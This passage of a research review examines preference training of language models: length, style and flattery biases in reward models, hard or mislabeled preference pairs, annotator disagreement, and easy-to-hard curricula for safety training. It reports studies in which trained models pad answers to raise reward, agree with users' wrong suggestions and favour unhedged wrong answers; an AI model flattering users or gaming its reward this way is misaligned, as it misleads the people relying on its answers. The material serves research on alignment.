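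Length balancing worked on Stack. The reward model lost accuracy, but the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers than before PPO (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO model. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward but left accuracy barely above chance, so the unbalanced reward model had learned almost nothing besides length. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the label. The reward model may have learned to reward something that tends to come with length, such as detail, though nobody tested this.

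Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, although it wasn't aimed at length. Responses still grew longer during PPO.

Changes to PPO itself had less effect. The researchers strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalized length and discarded long outputs. Responses were often shorter than with standard PPO and earned lower rewards, but they were still longer than before training. Penalizing length or discarding long outputs often stopped the reward from rising at all. DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets, for example from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT.

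Which surface feature is easy to learn, however, depends on what the annotators were judging. A reward model that the same researchers trained on harmlessness data gave longer responses lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless. By contrast, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on data that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and it favored longer responses.

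### When longer answers are better

Annotators may prefer long answers because these contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a response's quality has two parts. One is desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. The other is the amount of information, which usually grows with length.

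They tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than not. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers that covered the question in more detail won. GPT-4 was therefore rewarding something other than word count, although a reward model may be easier to fool than GPT-4.

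Length-controlled comparisons are meant to separate the two. One method, the length-controlled win rate, uses a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then removes the contribution of length. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length range, using five ranges of 200 words each. They tried both methods on three kinds of GPT-4 answer and also asked people for their preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind of answer won.

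| GPT-4's instructions | People, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched lengths | GPT-4 as judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate preferences between answers of equal length. Hu and colleagues criticize it for differing from people's ordinary preferences by up to 24 points, but the fairer comparison is with people who saw answers of matched length. That gap is about 6 points for concise answers, 2 for detailed ones and 10 for the last kind. Matching lengths directly still works better, leaving GPT-4 and people about one point apart.

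Most of the benefit of DPO remains when outputs are compared with references of matched length. For three sizes of the Tülu 2 language model, DPO raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the length-matched win rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% as much. The rest of the gain is a mixture of padding and useful detail, which length matching cannot separate.

These percentages don't contradict the much lower ones from WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues measured where the gains in a reward model's scores came from, while Hu and colleagues measured what a separate judge preferred. A language model can raise its reward mainly by writing more and still write somewhat better answers.

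### Style and honesty inside the model

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, but formatting may matter as much. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine which of a language model's internal concepts preference training relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can describe in a few words, such as "flattery" or "dashes in text".

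They left the language model unchanged and trained a small add-on to turn these features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. A language model then classified the features based on their descriptions. Style features concerned punctuation, lists and other formatting, while alignment features concerned ethics, safety and honesty.

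The add-on increased the share of active features related to style by 155% in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 256% in the nine-billion-parameter version. It decreased the share related to alignment by 44% and 54%, respectively.

To see which of these changes mattered, the researchers switched off the add-on's control of one group at a time and measured the training loss.

| | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
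|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without control of alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without control of style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Removing the style features undid 58% of the add-on's improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, compared with 1% and 6% for the alignment features. Per feature, style contributed about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and between five and six times as much in the larger.

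The larger model had relied on style, but when the researchers trained new add-ons without access to style features, it fit the preferences almost as well as before, with a loss of 2.62. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger.

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training uses polish as a proxy for quality. But their setup was unusual. The add-on acted on a single layer and badly damaged the models. The larger model's win rate in general conversation fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The automatic sorting of features agreed only moderately with human sorting. UltraFeedback may also teach little about values, since Bhatia and colleagues found that its chosen and rejected responses express almost the same ones. And because the study examined finished add-ons, it can't show whether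 style was learned first.

### Format, jargon and flattery

A reward model's higher scores for lists or flattery are a problem only if they don't match what people want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked this by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They then rewrote each altered response to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

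Four reward models trained on the same widely used dataset chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%.

The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the reward model's choice averaged 0.36, while the correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12. Reward models thus turned weak patterns into strong preferences, much as the length-biased models of 2023 did.

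Lists and flattery were partial exceptions. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models also chose flattering responses no more often than people did. Part of the flattery problem therefore lies in the labels: if annotators enjoy agreement, a model that learns their preferences perfectly will flatter, whatever order it sees the pairs in. Language models used as judges chose the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

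### How far newer reward models have improved

RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. The best of nearly 40 models tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% when the correct answer had the richer style and 46.6% when the wrong answer did. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for that model's successor, which has the same number of parameters. Since the average weights the three difficulty levels equally, the successor must score at least 78% on the hardest, where the wrong answer has the richer style.

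The improvement came largely from better data. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of the newer models selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Some recent models scored lower, including another in the same family at 82.6% and a 70-billion-parameter model from a different developer at 75.4%.

The 2024 results also suggest that values are not uniformly hard to learn. Liu and colleagues found that the leading model got 95.7% of safety comparisons right, but 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in programming. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the model's accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. Telling a refusal from bomb-making instructions is easy, so such pairs would probably be among the first a model learns.

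Length bias has also shrunk, and in some models it has reversed. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, four of them recent. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in magnitude, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 reported in 2023, although the earlier figures came from different prompts and responses. On school mathematics problems, the older model scored correct answers higher when they were long-winded, while several of the newer ones scored them lower.

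Suppressing length can also push a language model toward a different surface feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The model gave shorter responses, but it also expressed more confidence and got more factual questions wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both effects. This resembles the switch from one cue to the next that Scimeca and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

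Tone remains a weakness even in the best reward models. When *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred wrong answers without a hedge to the same answers with one, which rewards overconfidence where doubt is warranted.

To test for flattery, the researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and the successor model that averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench did so in 31%. The researchers reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from a model's internal representations. Doing the same for flattery also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

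## What hard pairs contain: value judgments, label errors and disagreement

A curriculum that neglects hard pairs can harm a model's values only if those pairs would have taught it something about values. Some would, but others have wrong labels, cause disagreement among annotators, or require skills the model lacks. No known study has measured how many hard pairs are of each kind. The few hard pairs that researchers have published as examples concern arithmetic, translation and silly chatter rather than honesty or harm.

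### Four reasons a pair resists learning

The honesty pair, in which a user asks whether the ending of a short story works, could be hard for any of four reasons.

| Reason | In the honesty pair | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The annotator skipped the story and picked the false compliment by mistake | Checking the label |
| Disagreement | Some annotators think a beginner needs encouragement more than criticism | Recording who chose what, or agreeing on a policy |
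| Limited capacity | The model can't follow the plot well enough to notice the contradiction | A more capable model |
| Subtlety | The model notices the contradiction but has not yet linked it to the label | More training on similar pairs |

Skipping a mislabeled pair does no harm, and the model can't yet learn much from a pair beyond its capacity. The clearest loss comes from skipping a subtle pair that the model could have learned from.

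A progress signal cannot easily separate these cases early in training. Self-prediction gain is proportional to the squared length of a bucket's average gradient. Suppose a fraction p of the labels in a bucket follow some rule and the rest contradict it. When training begins, the contradictions multiply the average gradient by 2p − 1, and therefore progress by (2p − 1)². If 75% of the labels follow the rule, progress is a quarter of what clean labels would give, and if 60% do, it is 1/25. The result is the same whether the other labels are mistakes or sincere minority opinions.

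If the model cannot represent the difference between the responses, the gradients from different pairs have no common direction and average to nearly zero. For a subtle distinction, the gradients have a common direction, but their average along it is small. In Im and Li's setting, first-step progress grows with the square of the distance between embeddings, so a perfectly labeled distinction with a fifth of the usual distance yields 1/25 of the usual progress. This is the same as for an obvious distinction with 60% agreement.

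Learning soon stops in the noisy bucket but can continue in the clean one. But that difference appears only after many draws, and a sampler that favors fast progress rarely draws from either bucket.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model does not know, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data that training cannot remove. Limited capacity and subtlety mainly cause epistemic uncertainty, while wrong labels and disagreement mainly cause aleatoric uncertainty. The Bradley-Terry model treats all the randomness in labels as weighted coin flips, so it has no separate terms for labeling errors and disagreement.

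### Measuring difficulty by learning order

Gao and colleagues have done the most thorough study of hard preference pairs. One of their two measures of difficulty is a pair's learned step, the training step after which its DPO margin stays above 0.4. They computed it only for pairs outside the training data, so that it would not depend on when the model saw a pair. They trained each of four models, with two to nine billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data and tracked 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The models learned these pairs in much the same order across all 40 runs.

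Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so for whole datasets the researchers used validation loss instead. This is a pair's loss under a model trained on the other half of the data. They repeated the random split three times and averaged each pair's losses. Validation loss correlated with learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models.

A validation loss above 0.69 means the model still ranks the pair's two responses in the wrong order after training. So the hardest pairs by this measure can include both pairs the model learns slowly and pairs that contradict what it learned from the rest of the data.

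### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7K, a smaller dataset with more carefully selected pairs. A reward model compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. When the pairs were ordered from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hardest ones. On UltraFeedback, training on difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models.

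In a separate comparison on AlpacaEval 2, training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Length-controlled win rates rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The scores for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of these gains, but the researchers' own controlled runs also showed gains.

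Removing the hard pairs did, however, lower all four models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral's score fell the most, from 30.4% to 14.5%, but it reached 28.6% when the researchers kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%. They attribute the drop to both the missing mathematics pairs and Mistral's tendency to give correct answers in the wrong format.

Dropping hard pairs had no consistent effect on TruthfulQA, the closest thing to an honesty test in the study. Three models lost between 1 and 2 points and the fourth gained 3. The benchmark covers common falsehoods, so a model could do well on it and still give false compliments.

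How many pairs are too hard depends on the model. For versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, performance peaked when training used the easiest 64%, 71% and 81% of Argilla-7K, respectively. The researchers estimated each peak by fitting a curve to ten runs. A 7B model also did better with its own difficulty ranking than with the 3B model's. A pair that harms a small model may therefore be useful to a larger one. Many models now in use have far more than 14 billion parameters, and the study does not establish whether dropping pairs for being too hard would help them.

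### Were the hard pairs mislabeled?

To test whether wrong labels explained the decline, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K and retrained Mistral. The decline remained, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing all the hard labels would help only if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, for example, 70% would be wrong after the reversal.

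A more selective test supports their conclusion better. When the researchers used a reward model to choose which UltraFeedback labels to reverse, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This test would still miss errors that the reward model shares with the original labels. They also tried changing the learning rate and mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch, but neither prevented the decline.

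Length did not explain difficulty either. Hard pairs tended to have longer responses, and outside ratings contradicted their labels more often, but easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily on both measures. This weakens the link between easy pairs and length that Singhal and colleagues found in older reward models. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the easy pairs tend to favor longer responses, possibly because of a bias in the data.

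They published nine pairs from Argilla-7K as illustrations:

- In the three easiest, the rejected response is baby talk full of giggling and bouncing.
- In the three of medium difficulty, the tasks are adding two large numbers, deciding whether a statement about cheerleaders follows from another, and translating Japanese into Filipino.
- In the three hardest, the chosen response is a rambling one and the rejected response is brief. The researchers consider at least two of these labels wrong.

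In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected answer is "Yes," and the chosen answer gushes about how much fun the World Cup will be. A model that had learned to penalize gushing would rank the three easiest pairs correctly and this one incorrectly, without understanding any of them. This is consistent with the claim that easy pairs teach tone. But this hard pair would teach the model nothing about values, and none of the nine preferences depends on honesty, harm or fairness.

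### Hard prompts without human labels

Human labeling mistakes and disagreements cannot directly explain difficulty when no person labels the pairs. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies a method in which a model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In this study, a prompt counts as hard if the average score of ten answers to it is low.

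The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts and for models trained on the same number of easier prompts.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

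Training on hard prompts still improved every model, but it helped Tülu and Mistral less than training on easier prompts did. For these two models, removing the hardest quarter of the full set gave slightly better results than training on everything. Without length control, Tülu's gap was wider, at 18.8% for hard prompts and 32.1% for easier ones, but its answers were also about 40% longer after training on easier prompts. Part of the apparent advantage of easier prompts is therefore probably due to longer answers.

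The gap nearly vanished for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about as many parameters as Tülu but performed better at the start. This supports the capacity explanation and suggests that capacity depends on earlier training as well as size. Xiao and colleagues also tried to improve the pairs for hard prompts by sampling 20 answers instead of 5, or by taking the chosen answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change raised final performance, nor did training on easy prompts before hard ones.

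The measure applies to prompts, so it is weak evidence of how hard two responses are to tell apart. A model may answer a difficult question badly on average and still produce one answer that is obviously better than another.

### An audit of two safety datasets

Label problems would matter most in data meant to teach safety. To build a cleaner dataset, PiKacHHU, Kumar and colleagues audited 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini classify every response as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

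These figures mostly reflect what the labels mean, rather than widespread mislabeling. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen response is the safer of the two, even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just the less helpful one. For example, when one prompt asks for a senator's home address, the rejected response refuses and the chosen one offers to help.

Kumar and colleagues' own counts imply that very few PKU-SafeRLHF labels are truly reversed, although they describe the labels as effectively inverted. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. These pairs made up 16.0% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8.0% of HH-RLHF. The other shares in the table are calculated from these two figures and the judge's percentages.

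| Judge's classification | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In more than four-fifths of the pairs in each dataset, both responses fall on the same side of the line, so a model cannot learn where the line is from those pairs, however much it trains on them.

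The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it classified as safe a response that people considered unsafe. If it made the same kind of error in the audit, the audit underestimates the share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and overestimates the share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF. But the 200 responses came from safety benchmarks rather than from the two datasets, so the judge's accuracy in the audit could differ.

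*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels are noisy, which fits the small number of reversals in the table. Its estimate for HH-RLHF is 38.97%, far above 1.8%, presumably because labels about helpfulness can be wrong even when both responses are safe. If that much noise were spread evenly, it would cut early progress to about a twentieth of what it would be with clean labels. According to the paper, the noise is uneven because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

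### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about preference pairs, but much of the disagreement concerns style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Annotators favored different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

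| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Safety and refusals were involved in between 20% and 41% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, depending on how much the three categories overlap, but in only 4% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. The share of value conflicts therefore depends heavily on the dataset. In both datasets, people disagreed more often about detail than about safety. If disputed pairs are hard to learn, many hard pairs concern the same surface features that are supposed to make pairs easy.

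A smaller study comes closest to separating value conflicts from mistakes. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three experienced members of their lab relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. The new majority label reversed the original in 25% of the pairs, and the annotators called both responses bad in another 25%. Among pairs with low agreement, the researchers attributed unreliable labels to clear mistakes in 2% of cases, subjective requests in 28%, different criteria in 29%, and different thresholds, such as how much harm is too much, in 37%.

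Among disputed pairs, genuine differences outnumber mistakes by 47 to 1, but this ratio excludes mistakes so obvious that all three annotators spotted them, which would be among the 25% of reversed labels. The categories also mix values with taste. A "different criterion" might be a preference for caution or for a casual tone, and a different threshold might concern harm or spelling.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish disagreements over safety labels that come from misunderstanding the task, from ambiguous policies, and from differences in values. They point out that the last two are often hard to separate. For example, a policy that asks for a "sense of brotherhood" is vague, and anyone who clarifies it has to choose whose idea of brotherhood counts.

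They also trained a simple model of each annotator, which predicted safety labels from the topics in a text, such as weapons or drugs. It was right more than 80% of the time when the annotators were language models. Disagreement can therefore follow stable patterns, which *Beyond Consensus* (2026) treats as learnable, unlike random variation. Standard preference training fits a single score to everyone's choices, so stable differences between people look like noise. A reward model given each annotator's identity might learn from pairs that otherwise yield no progress.

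Expertise does not remove these differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of mental-health responses to their professional frameworks and norms. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that culture is an important factor in safety labels even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

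Some labels may not reflect any view the annotator holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no stable opinion. They argue that annotators are especially likely to do this on value-laden questions, and less likely to when one response is clearly better. In two human-feedback datasets they analyzed, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. More training on such prompts would partly teach the model judgments that depend on which annotators were in the pool.

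### Are value judgments overrepresented among hard pairs?

Value judgments would be overrepresented among hard pairs if people disagree more about values than about other things and models find disputed items harder. Some evidence supports both conditions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators answered several questions about the same 100 moral dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.92 on what would benefit the person described but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable.

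Models also match human judgments less well when people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared a model judge with five human annotators. On a two-way rating, the judge's agreement with the winning human label was 0.93 when all five people agreed, but 0.76 when the largest group that agreed had only two people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that human disagreement predicted mismatches between models and annotators better than the annotators' demographics did. Part of this effect is unavoidable, because a judge can't match every annotator when the annotators disagree.

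Other evidence, however, suggests that many safety pairs contain a strong, consistent signal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Their accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except fully random labels, while accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions fell more sharply. The leading reward model's high safety score on RM-Bench also suggests such a signal. Contested judgments about harm are more likely to be among the hard pairs.

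Human disagreement is also a poor measure of how hard a pair is for a model to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models rank disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agree. One leading reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. Such a model may learn a disputed pair quickly if the label matches its existing bias toward a certain length or format.

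Researchers could make the missing measurement using the individual judgments that Zhang and colleagues released for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They would compute the learned step of every pair, then compare the causes of disagreement among fast and slow pairs. They would also need to classify the slow pairs on which people agree. Neglect would do the most damage for pairs that are slow to learn, concern values and have a label most people accept, and nobody yet knows how common these pairs are.

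## What happened when preference pairs were ordered by difficulty

Several groups have trained models on easy preference pairs before hard ones, and these models mostly did better than models trained in random order, including on safety tests. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, that learning easy pairs first keeps a model from learning values. It is weaker evidence about learning-progress curricula, because most of these schedules set the order of the data in advance, and few of the tests separate style from values.

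### Ordering by the gap in quality

Several later schedules build on Curri-DPO, which Pulkit Pattnaik and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a judge, such as GPT-4 or a person, ranks four responses to each prompt. The best response is the chosen one in every pair, and the rejected one is the worst response in the easy pair, the third-best in the medium pair and the second-best in the hard pair. Training has one stage for each level of difficulty, and the pairs within a stage come in random order.

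After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next. This resets all margins to zero. The penalty for drifting then applies only to changes since the last stage, so the model can move further from its original state than in ordinary DPO.

Suppose a judge ranked four responses to the short story with the broken ending. The worst might be a curt dismissal and the second-best a warm but false compliment. The model would then learn mostly tone from the easy pair and honesty from the hard pair. Curri-DPO uses a pair from every prompt at every stage, so it cannot leave out the hard pair.

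But the judge compares only responses to the same prompt, so a pair labeled easy for one prompt may be harder than a pair labeled hard for another. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to image generators, starting with pairs of images that a reward model ranks far apart.

### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues designed their own schedule, Staged-Competence, to put all pairs on a single scale. To measure how closely the untrained model's answer resembles each labeled response, they used a small sentence encoder to turn all three texts into vectors. A pair's score is

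cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher for vectors that point in more similar directions. A high score marks an easy pair.

They sorted the pairs by this score, split them into three equal buckets, one for each stage, and switched to a new reference model after each stage. Within a stage, the pool of available pairs grew until it included the whole bucket at the end. After a fraction s of the stage, the pool contained roughly the easiest √s of the bucket, so about half of the bucket was available a quarter of the way through.

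The researchers removed the built-in safeguards from LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B and trained the models on PiKacHHU, in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe response. They repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the models on three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three sets.

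| Method | Order of pairs | New reference models | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | No | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | Easy pairs first, harder ones added | No | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Yes | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
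| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool within each | Yes | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by an average of 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO, and had the lowest rate for every model on every test set. It also cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the models' safeguards from 37.4% to 20.9%. The harmful response rate fell by about the same proportion in rare and common categories of harm. It fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the more common ones.

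Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data rose by only 1 to 3 points. A developer who tracked only this measure would have missed most of the benefit and could just as easily miss harm from a different curriculum.

The growing pool seems to matter more than the new reference models. On its own, it reduced the average rate to 13.9%, while Curri-DPO's stages and new reference models reduced it to 19.1%. (Kumar and colleagues ran Curri-DPO with their own difficulty score, because PiKacHHU does not supply four ranked responses per prompt.)

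But a growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let d be a pair's rank within its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool after a fraction d² of the stage. Summing its chances of selection from then on gives about 2(1 − d) times as many draws over the whole stage as under random sampling, so the easiest pairs get twice the usual training and the hardest get almost none. By this calculation, the hardest tenth of the whole dataset gets about 30% of its usual training under Staged-Competence and 10% under a growing pool without stages.

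These two methods trained least on the hardest pairs, and the resulting models gave the fewest harmful responses. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using those pairs less, as when Gao and colleagues dropped them. Kumar and colleagues did not test this with a control that drew each pair just as often but in random order.

In this study, a pair counts as hard when the model's own answer resembles the unsafe response, even if the difference between the two responses is obvious, so hard pairs are not especially subtle. The results show that an easy-first curriculum can make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, but not whether it would also preserve finer judgments, such as telling a true compliment from a false one.

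Two checks suggest that the models learned more than the style of a refusal, which alone could earn good scores on these tests. They almost never refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, with a highest refusal rate of 1.1% under Staged-Competence. They also assigned lower probability to unsafe text well beyond the opening words. With the curriculum, this suppression was about three times as strong as with ordinary DPO over the first 128 tokens, and 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th. However, general knowledge declined slightly, with scores on the MMLU test falling by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

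Staged-Competence trained on 75% of the data matched or beat ordinary DPO trained on all of it on every test set, for both LLaMA and Qwen. With 50%, it still did better on LLaMA but worse on Qwen. These were single runs, and the researchers sampled equally from all three buckets, so the smaller datasets kept their share of hard pairs. In other single runs, the advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. For models that started with their safeguards intact, harmful responses were already rare, and the largest improvement was a drop from 6.7% to 3.8%.

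### Two kinds of difficulty

A preference pair can be hard because the prompt is complex or because the two responses are close in quality. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They measured prompt complexity by having a model write ten answers to each prompt and computing how much the answers varied in perplexity under a separate language model. They measured closeness in quality by the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.12 on UltraFeedback.

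The researchers sorted the pairs into a grid of nine cells, with three levels of each kind of difficulty, and trained on one cell after another. Diagonal routes, in which both kinds of difficulty rise together, worked best. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user questions, Llama-3-8B won 41.2% of comparisons after training on the best diagonal route, 38.5% after training on pairs ordered by rating gap alone, and 35.2% after ordinary DPO.

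The diagonal route helped most on difficult material, beating ordinary DPO by 12.8 points on test prompts from the hardest cell and 4.2 points on those from the easiest. Mathematics improved more than any other type of question. Starting with easy pairs therefore did not hurt performance on hard ones, at least where "hard" means complex questions and closely rated answers.

It is less clear how much the model learned from the hardest cell, which came last of the nine. The researchers lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. If one curve covered the whole run, the hardest cell received about 11% of the training steps but only 0.3% of the summed learning rate. The model would then have learned very little from that cell directly, and its better performance on hard prompts would have come mostly from easier pairs.

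Li, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, let the two kinds of difficulty advance at separate speeds. Their method, DECOPO, uses the same measure of prompt complexity. Its second measure, output ambiguity, is high when the ratings of the two responses are close. Training starts in the easiest cell of a similar grid, and each kind of difficulty has its own pace, which starts at 1. A cell opens once both paces have reached its level. After each pass through the available data, a pace rises by

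0.3 · (1 + mastery), where mastery = 1 / (1 + loss)

Mastery of complexity is calculated from the loss on pairs with clear preferences and either simple or complex prompts. Mastery of ambiguity is calculated from the loss on pairs with simple prompts and either clear or ambiguous preferences.

According to the paper, the pace for complexity rose from 1.0 to 2.4 in the first 30% of training, while the pace for ambiguity rose slowly and caught up later. The researchers conclude that models learn to understand prompts before they learn to make fine distinctions between responses. They also found that complex prompts mainly changed the model's earlier layers, while ambiguous pairs with simple prompts mainly changed its later ones.

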